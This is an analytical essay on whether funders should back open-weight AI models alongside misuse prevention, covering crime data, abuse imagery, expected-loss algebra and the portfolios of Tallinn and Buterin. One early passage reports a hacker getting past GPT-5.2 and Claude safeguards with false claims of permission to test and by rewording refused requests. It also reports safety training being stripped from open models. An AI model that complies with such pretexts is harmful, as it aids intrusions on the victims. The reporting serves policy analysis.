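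Developers of closed models can search their records for criminal use, but nobody can do that for a model on someone's own computer. Suppose criminals run 1,000 operations with each kind of model, and 10% of the closed-model operations are detected but only 1% of the open-model ones. The public record would contain 100 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases. These detection rates are invented, but a large difference is plausible. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that people running an open model can disable features, such as watermarks, that might identify its output, and leave no record with any provider.

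Even victims may not know which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July break-in but couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model. It found out because OpenAI came forward.

Detection bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because closed models also appear in a case that did not come from an AI company's monitoring. A hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and a security group called OALABS Research obtained his working files from a server he had compromised. Uren describes him as not very skilled. He had edited his CV on the same server, which revealed his identity.

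He got past the models' safeguards by telling them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued. He had little reason to use an open model, although Uren thinks one running on local hardware could now do the same work.

Closed models may have become harder to fool since then. When Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar story on GLM-5.3, it complied 64% of the time, and a copy with its refusals removed complied every time. They report that none of their techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, so an outside test would be more convincing. If the result holds, criminals will have more reason to switch to open models. Fewer of their crimes would then appear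 in the companies' reports, and AI crime could look rarer in the public record because it had become harder to detect.

### Open image models are already causing serious harm

Open models are the main problem when it comes to synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues found that altered open image models are the most common tools for making it. Many image models run on a good home computer, so users can avoid the filters on a company's service. They can also adapt a model to make images that look like a particular person.

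The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These counts include videos made with any AI tool and depend partly on where the charity's analysts look, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that two public sites hosted almost 35,000 image models altered to imitate real, identifiable people. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of them targeted women, and many had descriptions that suggested sexual use. Someone could make one with as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The download count doesn't show how many images people made or how many were sexual. But unlike the risk of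 an engineered pandemic, this harm already has many identifiable targets.

A more realistic open video model could add a lot to the problem of abuse imagery, even if it came from a small developer that nobody considers close to the frontier. Funders who check only for catastrophic risks would overlook such a model. A new open language model adds almost nothing to this problem, however good it is at hacking or biology.

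### Fraud depends less on having the newest model

AI can help fraudsters write convincing messages, translate them and adapt them to each victim. De Gregorio also lists fake profiles and imitated voices on phone calls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes scams among the likely misuses of open models but does not estimate how much these models add to fraud.

The added fraud risk from a new frontier release is probably small. A romance scammer needs fluent, patient conversation, which older models can already provide, and still has to find victims and move the money without getting caught. Cheaper models might matter more than smarter ones, because they let a scammer keep up thousands of conversations at once. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the money lost to fraud is due to AI, let alone to open models.

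### Frequent harms and rare disasters call for different comparisons

Hacking can cause both routine losses and disasters. Suppose a new open model lets criminals break into 200 more small companies a year, at a cost of $100,000 each. That adds $20 million in losses a year. Suppose the model also raises the annual chance of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals and payments from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and that such an attack would cost $50 billion. That adds an average of $50 million a year, although most decades would pass without such an attack.

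These numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the ranking. Researchers could estimate the routine losses by tracking break-ins over time, but they can learn little about the chance of a national disaster from a simulated network without defenders. The worst biological attack would probably kill far more people than the worst hack, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading, while people can usually restore computers from backups and fix the flaw.

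Abuse imagery doesn't fit into this calculation, because money can't measure the harm it does to a child, or to a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake video of her. Its seriousness also doesn't depend on a guess about a future disaster. A funder could reasonably accept the risk of publishing a language model and still refuse to fund an open video model.

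## When do the two kinds of grant hedge each other, and when do they cancel?

A foundation that funds both open models and misuse prevention may reduce the risks of monopoly and misuse, or its grants may cancel each other out. Simple algebra can distinguish the two cases, but nobody has good values for most of the variables.

### An open grant has to beat the prevention grant it replaces

Suppose a funder fears two disasters, lasting concentration of power and catastrophic misuse. The expected loss is the chance of each disaster multiplied by its cost:

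Expected loss = *p* × *K* + *q* × *M*

Here *p* is the chance of lasting concentration and *K* is the harm it would cause, while *q* is the chance of catastrophic misuse and *M* is the harm that would cause. A dollar spent on open models lowers *p* by *a* but raises *q* by *b*. A dollar spent on misuse prevention lowers *q* by *c*.

An open dollar therefore reduces the expected loss by *aK* − *bM*, so it helps if *aK* is larger than *bM*. But the same dollar spent on prevention would reduce the loss by *cM*, so the open dollar is the better choice only if *aK* is larger than (*b* + *c*)*M*.

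To keep misuse risk unchanged, a funder has to spend *b*/*c* dollars on preventing misuse for every dollar it spends on open models, where *b* is the risk that a dollar for open models adds and *c* is the risk that a dollar for prevention removes. If *c* is twice *b*, the funder has to spend 50 cents on prevention for every dollar it spends on open models.

A package of both grants never does more good per dollar than the better of the two, because its return is an average of theirs. A funder who cared only about expected loss, and whose last dollar did as much good as the first, would put everything into one kind of grant. Offsetting makes sense only for other reasons, such as diminishing returns or a duty to the people who bear the added risk.

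Offsetting is also harder than the ratio makes it look. DNA screening doesn't prevent hacking, so each kind of misuse needs its own offset. And the weights stay available after the grant ends, whereas a screening scheme stops working when its money runs out.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose lasting concentration would be as bad as 100 million deaths, and a catastrophic misuse would kill 10 million people. Counting lost freedom in deaths is crude, but comparing the two harms requires a common unit. Suppose also that a $10 million open grant lowers the chance of concentration by 2 in a million and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse by 5 in a million, while a $10 million prevention grant lowers the chance of misuse by 10 in a million.

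On average, the open grant averts the equivalent of 200 deaths and causes 50, for a net benefit of 150. The prevention grant averts 100, so the open grant is better. Offsetting the open grant's added misuse with prevention would cost another $5 million, and the $15 million package would avert a net 200 deaths, or 133 per $10 million.

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, to change the answer.

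| Input | Invented value | Prevention grant is better if it is | Open grant does net harm if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, fall in the chance of concentration | 2 in a million | below 1.5 | below 0.5 |
| *b*, rise in the chance of misuse | 5 in a million | above 10 | above 20 |
| *c*, fall in the chance of misuse from prevention | 10 in a million | above 15 | (no effect) |
| *K*, cost of concentration | 100 million deaths | below 75 million | below 25 million |
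| *M*, cost of misuse | 10 million deaths | above 13.3 million | above 40 million |

The answer is most sensitive to *a* and *K*. If open models were a quarter less effective at preventing concentration than the funder thought, prevention would catch up, while the added misuse would have to double to have the same effect. A funder with these numbers should therefore put more effort into finding out whether open models spread power than into refining its misuse estimates.

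Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured *a*, and it could be negative if a closer race made a takeover easier. Nobody has measured *b* for trained biologists either.

### Small additions to risk can accumulate

The calculation depends on the marginal risk of what a grant funds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating that risk. An assessor identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could build new defences, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

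They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own assessments, open models added little risk when used to find software flaws, but a lot when used to make sexual images of real people. The judgement about software is less convincing now that GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, because it depended on an explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

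Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added benefits against the added risks. The expected-loss calculation can weigh them, but only if someone supplies the numbers.

The answer also depends on what the assessor compares the new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge whether a risk is acceptable against a stable baseline. AI developers have no shared baseline, and the ones they use shift whenever somebody releases a stronger model.

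Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can then compound into a large one. Suppose developers consider a release safe if it adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the previous one. After ten such releases, the risk can be 2.6 times what it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such exponential growth is especially serious for open weights, because developers can't withdraw the earlier models.

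The right baseline depends on the decision. A funder considering one grant needs to know what that grant would change, so it should compare the model it would fund with those that already exist. A government writing a rule for all releases should compare a world with the whole series of releases to a world with none of them.

### Someone else's release shrinks the benefit along with the harm

Suppose there is a chance *s* that another developer would publish similar weights at about the same time anyway. If this possibility reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, the open grant is worth (1 − *s*) × (*aK* − *bM*). The grant's net effect is then smaller, but whether it is good or harmful doesn't change.

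But the prevention grant keeps its full value, so in the worked example it becomes worth more than the open grant once the chance of a similar release exceeds one in three. Funders who dismiss the harm because others would release the weights anyway therefore also have a reason to spend the money on something else.

For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its release of gpt-oss to do limited new harm. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable safety evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They could hardly have trained those models from scratch in that time, so similar weights would probably have been released anyway. That supports OpenAI's estimate of the harm, but it also means gpt-oss did less to spread control over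 AI.

The benefit and the harm may also shrink by different amounts. For example, a donor might fund American open models when better Chinese ones already exist. Attackers don't care where a model comes from, but some organisations avoid Chinese models. An American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore gives attackers almost nothing new, but it still gives those organisations some independence. If it kept 30% of the benefit in the worked example and 10% of the harm, its net value would be 55 deaths averted. That grant is fairly safe, but not as good as the prevention grant.

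If the American model then overtook the Chinese ones, attackers would gain a better model than any they could already download, while a company happy with Kimi would gain little extra independence. With 30% of the benefit and all of the harm, the net value would fall to 10. A campaign to catch up with China therefore adds little misuse while American models are behind, but much more once it succeeds.

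Government policy could change these proportions. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, and in Anthropic's July post he points out that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would make American open models more valuable to those businesses without changing what attackers could download. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, an American release would do more good and more harm as the existing Chinese models went out of date.

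*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four policies in a more detailed mathematical model: weights with few restrictions, open weights with safeguards, early access for defenders followed by open release, and permanent control. Each policy is best under some assumptions. Permanent control is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. When misuse is severe but defenders benefit a lot from broad access, giving them a head start and then releasing the weights is better. Fast substitution by adversaries doesn't justify release on its own.

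This reasoning also creates a problem when everyone uses it. Suppose two funders are each 90% sure that the other will release a dangerous model. Each takes responsibility for 10% of the harm, so together they take responsibility for only 20%. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, objects that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering lives, and that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks. The objection is strongest when funders could reach an agreement. If the other developer won't negotiate, refusing to release may be admirable, but it prevents very little harm.

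A funder that dropped its safeguards because a competitor had none could add risk even if the model it funds were no more capable than the competitor's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that some harms grow with the number of users, and that one company's lower standards could lead many others to lower theirs.

### Misuse could cause the concentration that funders fear

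A mass-casualty attack carried out with AI could also concentrate control of the technology, by persuading a government to restrict advanced AI to a few approved companies or its own agencies. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) mentions that misuse can encourage strict regulation.

Let *r* be the chance that a catastrophic misuse leads to lasting concentration. The total harm from misuse is then *M* + *rK*, which makes open grants less attractive and prevention grants more attractive. If *r* is 5% in the worked example, the open grant's net benefit falls from 150 to 125, and the prevention grant's rises from 100 to 150. The prevention grant has the higher net benefit once *r* is more than about 3.3%.

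If *r* were above 40%, the open grant would increase the overall chance of concentration, because the crackdowns it provoked would raise that chance more than spreading power would lower it. So even a funder who worries only about monopoly has a reason to pay for misuse prevention.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that a small AI-assisted attack would be enough to cause a crackdown. If he's right, a crackdown could be much more likely than a disaster. But a ban on new open weights wouldn't necessarily give anyone lasting control over other people. Alexander thinks there are other ways to stay independent of AI companies, though they are "fewer and harder". A government could also respond by requiring safety tests or better DNA screening, neither of which has to concentrate control.

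A monopoly can also increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* calls concentrated power a crucial factor in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The people who control a powerful model might abuse it themselves, and nobody outside would be able to match it.

Someone could also steal a closed model and remove its safeguards, much as someone who downloads an open model could. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. This risk lowers *b*, because keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee that attackers won't get them. The effect is probably small, since a government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, while an open release also reaches people who could never have stolen it.

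### Some prevention grants cancel open grants completely

Some ways of preventing misuse also concentrate power. For example, a donor might campaign for a licence that only the largest AI companies could afford. Let *d* be the amount by which each dollar spent on prevention raises the chance of concentration. *d* is probably close to zero for pathogen detection and much higher for the licensing campaign.

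A mixture of grants lowers the misuse risk if the funder spends more than *b*/*c* dollars on prevention for each dollar it spends on open models. It lowers the concentration risk if the funder spends less than *a*/*d* dollars on prevention for each of those dollars. The mixture can therefore reduce both risks only if *b*/*c* is smaller than *a*/*d*.

In the worked example, *b*/*c* is 0.5. These are three possible results, depending on the kind of prevention:

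- If $10 million of prevention raises the chance of concentration by 1 in a million, any amount between 50 cents and $2 of prevention per open dollar lowers both risks.
- If it raises that chance by 4 in a million, a funder who spends $10 million on open models and $5 million on prevention leaves both risks exactly where they were.
- If it raises that chance by 8 in a million, spending 40 cents on prevention per open dollar makes both risks worse.

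A portfolio holder should therefore look for ways to prevent misuse that don't limit who can use AI. If it funds both an open-model developer and a campaign to stop that developer publishing, the grants will cancel much of each other's effect. Funding the same developer alongside a DNA-screening scheme avoids this problem. Even if the screening only offsets the misuse that the model adds, the portfolio still lowers the chance of concentration.

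### Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to fund both

Investors hedge by buying something that pays off when their main bet fails. A funder who isn't sure how dangerous open models are could treat pathogen detection as a hedge, since it is most valuable if the models turn out to be very dangerous.

However, a charity usually has less reason than an investor to even out its results. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Worldview Diversification* that a foundation faces nothing like bankruptcy if it fails to do any good, so it can take large risks to do more good on average. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was writing about how it should divide its money. His argument applies less well to open models, because the funder may help cause a disaster rather than just waste a grant, and many people think avoiding harm should count for more than it does in an average.

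Karnofsky still recommends spreading money across worldviews, meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour different kinds of giving. One of his reasons is diminishing returns. He guesses that in some causes, giving ten times as much might achieve only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the money does 5 units of good in the best one's cause and 1 in each of the others. Spreading the money does 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best cause does only 10.

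The split doesn't have to be equal. If there were only two causes, one five times as good as the other, and the same diminishing returns applied throughout, the best division would give the better cause ten times as much. A funder who strongly favours open models could therefore have good reason to make some prevention grants, but not necessarily large ones.

His other main reason is fairness. People with different values might agree, before knowing who would become rich, that whoever did would pay for everyone's most important causes until returns diminished. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) develops this idea into separate pots of money for different worldviews, with possible "fairness agreements" between them.

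Karnofsky's examples mostly involve causes that don't damage each other. Paying for better conditions for chickens doesn't increase malaria. But an open-model grant can make a misuse programme's work harder, so giving each worldview its own budget isn't enough. A fair agreement would probably require the open-model budget to pay *b*/*c* dollars into the misuse budget for each dollar it spent. This offset never reduces expected loss more than the better single grant does, but it makes sense as compensation because it leaves the people who worry about misuse no worse off.

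Diversification is also a poor substitute for finding out the facts. People disagree about *b* mostly because nobody has done the right experiments, and it would be odd to fund both opinions for years rather than pay for a laboratory trial with trained biologists. But more research won't fully settle the relative size of *K* and *M*, because it depends partly on value judgments, such as how many deaths people should risk to avoid living under permanent domination.

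### Opposed donors could both gain from a deal

When different donors hold the two views, they can negotiate. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

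If one donor planned to spend $1 million lobbying against restrictions on open models and another planned to spend $1 million lobbying for them, they could put the $2 million into DNA screening instead. This also works with unequal amounts. If one donor had planned to give $10 million and the other $1 million, they could redirect $1 million each, and the larger donor would still spend the remaining $9 million on lobbying.

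Both donors can still prefer the deal if they disagree somewhat about whose campaign works better. Suppose each donor thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks the two campaigns together would do as much good as $500,000 for their own side. If each also thinks a dollar for DNA screening does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign, both prefer the $2 million for screening.

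Building an open model and preventing misuse aren't exact opposites, so those donors would need a different deal. Suppose a misuse donor plans to campaign against a release but would drop the campaign in return for $2 million of extra screening. If the donor behind the release would pay up to $3 million to avoid the campaign, spending any amount between $2 million and $3 million on screening leaves both better off by their own standards.

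Ord thinks the main obstacle to a deal is trust. The donors can check receipts to see whether the money arrived, but they will find it much harder to know what the other side would have done without the deal. The open-model donor may have planned to fund screening anyway, or the developer may never have intended to publish. The misuse donor would also be sensible to insist on payment before the release, because nobody can take the weights back if the money stops.

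Deals like these could reward threats. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A developer could similarly announce a dangerous release to collect money for cancelling or delaying it. A trade also has to look good only to the people who make it. Those who might die in a pandemic have no say, and they might not accept two donors' estimate of a fair offset.

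People have tried to organise trades like Ord's. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the money to charities instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law. Grants for AI research or DNA screening aren't election contributions, so donors would avoid that problem.

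### Greenblatt weighs deaths from misuse against AI takeover

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made one of the few attempts to estimate both sides, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He wrote it soon after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He worries mainly about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, rather than about people using AI to control others. In the terms used above, *K* is the harm from a takeover and *a* is how much open models reduce its chance.

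Greenblatt estimates that publishing models that could give amateurs this much help would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping them behind good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the annual chance would rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a rise of about 0.3 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic.

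He values the lost lives at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. But he puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open releases would need to reduce that figure by only one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 lives.

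Greenblatt thinks the reduction would probably be large enough. Researchers outside AI companies can retrain open models and study their internal workings, which helps them learn how to make AI safe. Open releases also show the public what AI can do, which he thinks might reduce the risk of people using AI to stage a coup.

But such a tiny effect is enough to decide the answer. If open models raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000 instead, they would cause another 100,000 deaths on top of those from misuse. Greenblatt accepts that open models might help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends on the direction of an effect that nobody has measured.

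Commenters on the post questioned both sides of his estimate. One pointed out that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers could preserve most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the largest closed. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a fairly large Llama model and would probably move to bigger ones, but he agreed that the benefit was very uncertain.

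Another commenter doubted that many terrorists want to maximise deaths, since there are already cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly anyone uses them. Greenblatt agreed that potential attackers are few but said a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his low probabilities. Someone else thought 0.1 points was too low. Others worried that a pandemic would impair governments' judgement at a critical time, or that countries such as North Korea could adapt near-frontier models they couldn't build themselves.

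In the Massachusetts trial, AI gave beginners no clear advantage. This suggests that the models of that time helped less than he assumed, so his estimate of deaths was probably too high for them.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who are mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against them, because fighting the supporters of open models would hurt them politically. Alexander gives similar advice for similar reasons.

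He thinks open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. He expects the biological risk to get much worse once models can help design new weapons.

Greenblatt also suggests ways to make the trade less terrible. He guesses that removing dangerous virology from a model's training data might cut the biological risk by a factor of two or three. Much better DNA screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs. And if AI companies gave outside safety researchers deeper access to closed models, he thinks publishing the weights would have much less benefit.

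## How do funders who hold both bets behave?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives money both to keep AI from concentrating power and to prevent catastrophes. He has directed about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The fund publishes its grants in unusual detail, so outsiders can check what his anti-concentration money funds.

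### Tallinn's fund gives each value its own evaluators

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added Freedom and Fairness tracks alongside its Main track. Freedom evaluators look for ways to stop governments, companies or anyone else from using AI to concentrate authority. Fairness evaluators look for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* explains that each value tends to attract one side of politics, so a panel seeking agreement might neglect both. The fund therefore gives each value a few evaluators who care strongly about it, though evaluators in all three tracks can fund any eligible application.

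The 2025 round had six Main evaluators and three in each specialised track. For every application, each evaluator estimated how much good the next dollar would do at each size of grant. Tallinn made similar estimates for the evaluators themselves, to decide how much of his money each should direct. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new funding platform that uses the same process, in which evaluators next take turns giving money to whichever application they think will do the most good with it. The fund also adds a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

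Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each. One thinks a dollar for project A does 9 units of good, and the other two think it does none. All three think a dollar for project B does 4 units. Project A's average is 3, so a panel that averaged the estimates would give everything to B. If the evaluators instead take turns giving out their money, the first gives $100,000 to A and the other two give $200,000 in total to B.

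The fund wants this result because it would rather back projects that one evaluator loves than projects that everyone finds acceptable. That works well for unusual research, where the worst outcome is usually wasted money, but it would work badly for dangerous model weights, because the most optimistic evaluator could be the one who underestimated the harm, and nobody could take the weights back. Evaluators who object can publicly disown a recommendation, but that doesn't block it. At least two did so in 2025 for Ovelle Bio, which still got a $667,000 recommendation.

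The process also has no separate way to record that one grant makes another less useful. An evaluator who thought an open model would create more work for a DNA-screening scheme would have to adjust both estimates by hand. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, complains that evaluators have to combine many conflicting considerations into one value per dollar. In 2026 they had more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours on the whole round. That is at most nine minutes per application, which is too short for a careful estimate of marginal risk. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time.

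### The "freedom" money did not go to open weights

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations, and the fund put the round's total at $34.33 million. Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million of that, three and a half times the maximum the fund had expected. Fairness evaluators recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than expected. The fund calls its list incomplete, but the Freedom amounts on it add up to the full $13.99 million, so the list shows where all of that money was meant to go.

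None of the recipients is a well-known developer of open-weight models. The table shows the three largest Freedom recommendations and some others that relate to open models or misuse. The totals include money from Fairness evaluators and the simulated evaluator, so the middle columns don't always add up to the totals.

| Recipient | Freedom evaluators | Main evaluators | Total | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
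| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,561,000 | $46,000 | $1,607,000 | Campaigning to halt the development of superhuman AI |
| PIBBSS | $1,002,000 | $12,000 | $1,014,000 | Bringing researchers from other fields into AI safety |
| RAND's technology and security centre | $749,000 | $274,000 | $1,022,000 | Policy research |
| Encode | $504,000 | $12,000 | $516,000 | Advocacy for AI regulation |
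| Palisade Research | $441,000 | $477,000 | $1,133,000 | Demonstrating dangerous AI behaviour |
| Foresight Institute | $142,000 | $33,000 | $175,000 | Research hubs, grants and prizes |
| SecureDNA | $77,000 | $1,423,000 | $1,500,000 | Screening DNA orders |
| SecureBio | $0 | $754,000 | $754,000 | Preventing engineered pandemics |

Several of these groups work against the release of frontier weights, directly or indirectly. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the race to superhuman AI, which would rule out open frontier models along with closed ones. Palisade showed in 2023 that it could remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from expensive models. Many supporters of open models fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

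The choice of evaluators helps explain this. Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom evaluators in 2025, has long argued that nothing can make open frontier weights safe. Someone who expects superhuman AI, or the first company to build it, to rule everyone could sincerely see a halt as the best way to protect freedom. MIRI's grant makes sense on that view, but not on the view that people become free by owning copies of the technology.

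The Freedom track's stated aims don't require open weights either. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists free speech, privacy and other personal liberties, and self-government for territories that want to regulate technology in their own way. The Fairness track has the aims closest to the case for open models, which are resisting monopolies in advanced AI and widening access to it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, was one of that track's evaluators in 2025. The track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, which studies AI policy.

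The labels only loosely describe what the money funded. Applications that named freedom as an aim, alone or alongside fairness, received $11.82 million from all evaluators combined, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom evaluators' money went to applications that hadn't named freedom. Tallinn promised most of the money for MIRI and PIBBSS as matching funds, which they could collect only by raising donations elsewhere.

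The grant to the Foresight Institute is one of the better examples in the table of funding against concentration. The institute offers researchers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin because it fears that AI is centralising "compute, talent, and decision-making power" (*AI for Science & Safety Nodes*). The hubs could help people outside the big laboratories without anyone publishing a frontier model. But the grant was $175,000, about half a percent of the round.

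SecureBio and SecureDNA together received about 6.6% of the recommended money, almost all of it from Main evaluators. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated spending another $5 million and allocated $780,000 of it, about 16%, to SecureBio, the charity that receives the money for both projects. When the fund simulated adding a further $10 million, SecureBio gained only $170,000 more. The evaluators evidently thought this work deserved more than it got, but that its returns would diminish quickly.

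### Tallinn's harder conflict is between restriction and freedom

The conflict in Tallinn's portfolio comes from the restrictions he supports. His grants don't pay for stronger model weights, so they don't add misuse risk that his biosecurity grants have to offset.

In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Liron Shapira, a podcaster and one of the fund's 2026 evaluators, summarises Tallinn's priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. They include speed limits on training, committees that can veto large deployments, and global off switches. Each of these gives somebody authority over AI. If large companies or one government came to control a veto committee, that would be the kind of concentration of power that Freedom evaluators are supposed to prevent. Publishing frontier weights would also weaken the committee, since it couldn't veto what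 people do with copies they already have.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent $4.1 million in 2024 on a grant round for hardware-enabled guarantees, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The idea is to build chips that can enforce or prove compliance with agreed rules. Such chips could spread power or concentrate it, depending on who wrote the rules and who could change them.

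By default, Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recipients to release their intellectual property as open source, with exceptions such as designs for tamper-evident parts that publication might weaken. A recipient that trained a powerful model would presumably have to publish the weights unless the fund made another exception. This has hardly mattered so far, because most recipients produce research, software or policy proposals.

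Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Shapira describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so some of his giving depends on the success of a company that keeps its best models closed. Tallinn has acknowledged that it is fair to ask why he invests in a technology he fears, but he denies that AI would have arrived much more slowly without him. If he is right, his investment did less harm, but any good influence it had was also smaller. The same reasoning applies to the argument that someone else would have published a model anyway.

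The fund planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026, including $2–4 million through the Freedom track, and to announce its main recommendations in September. The 2025 evaluators far exceeded the same estimate, so the planned sum is a poor guide to how much the Freedom evaluators will direct.

### Buterin pays for open technology and for defence

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has tried harder than Tallinn to combine openness and misuse prevention in a single theory. He calls it d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration, and first set it out in a late 2023 essay that he later discussed with 80,000 Hours. "Differentiated" means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Examples include secure software, air filtering and faster vaccines.

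Defence alone could still concentrate power. For example, a government might stop most attacks by watching everyone. Buterin therefore prefers defences that people can use and check without trusting a central authority, and he endorsed "a security-focused open-source movement" in the 2023 essay, as quoted by Unchained. In terms of the earlier algebra, he wants prevention that lowers misuse risk without raising concentration risk.

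Buterin went further in a July 2025 essay, moving away from his earlier preference for permissive software licences, which let anyone use code with almost no conditions. He now favours copyleft, which requires people who distribute software built on shared code to publish their own code too. One of his reasons is that large organisations may otherwise take everything that smaller ones publish and give nothing back. Tallinn's fund requires permissive licences for software, so although both donors demand open source, they disagree about how it should spread power.

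Another 2025 essay argued that openness should extend from a device's chips to its software, so that users can verify what it does. In early 2026 Buterin pledged about $45 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, to such open and verifiable technology. A secure phone or an open air-quality monitor gives almost no help to someone making a weapon, so funding this technology is much safer than releasing a frontier model. However, users still depend on somebody else to train their AI models.

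Vitalik Buterin has funded defence against pandemics through Balvi, which he set up for work on Covid and later outbreaks. So in a sense he holds both bets, and they fit together well because the open projects he funds are mostly defensive.

But these sums are small for the job. The US government spent more than $10 billion on Operation Warp Speed, over 200 times the size of Buterin's pledge. If frontier weights were released next year and helped someone make a contagious pathogen, donors on this scale couldn't pay for the vaccines. d/acc works as a plan for living with open models only if governments also pay for the defences and the defences are ready in time.

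### Buterin's fallback is a pause that nobody can exempt themselves from

Buterin accepts that defensive technology might not be ready before very dangerous AI. He therefore added two proposals in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Coinlive's summary, one is legal liability for harm, which could fall on users, companies that offer AI services, or developers.

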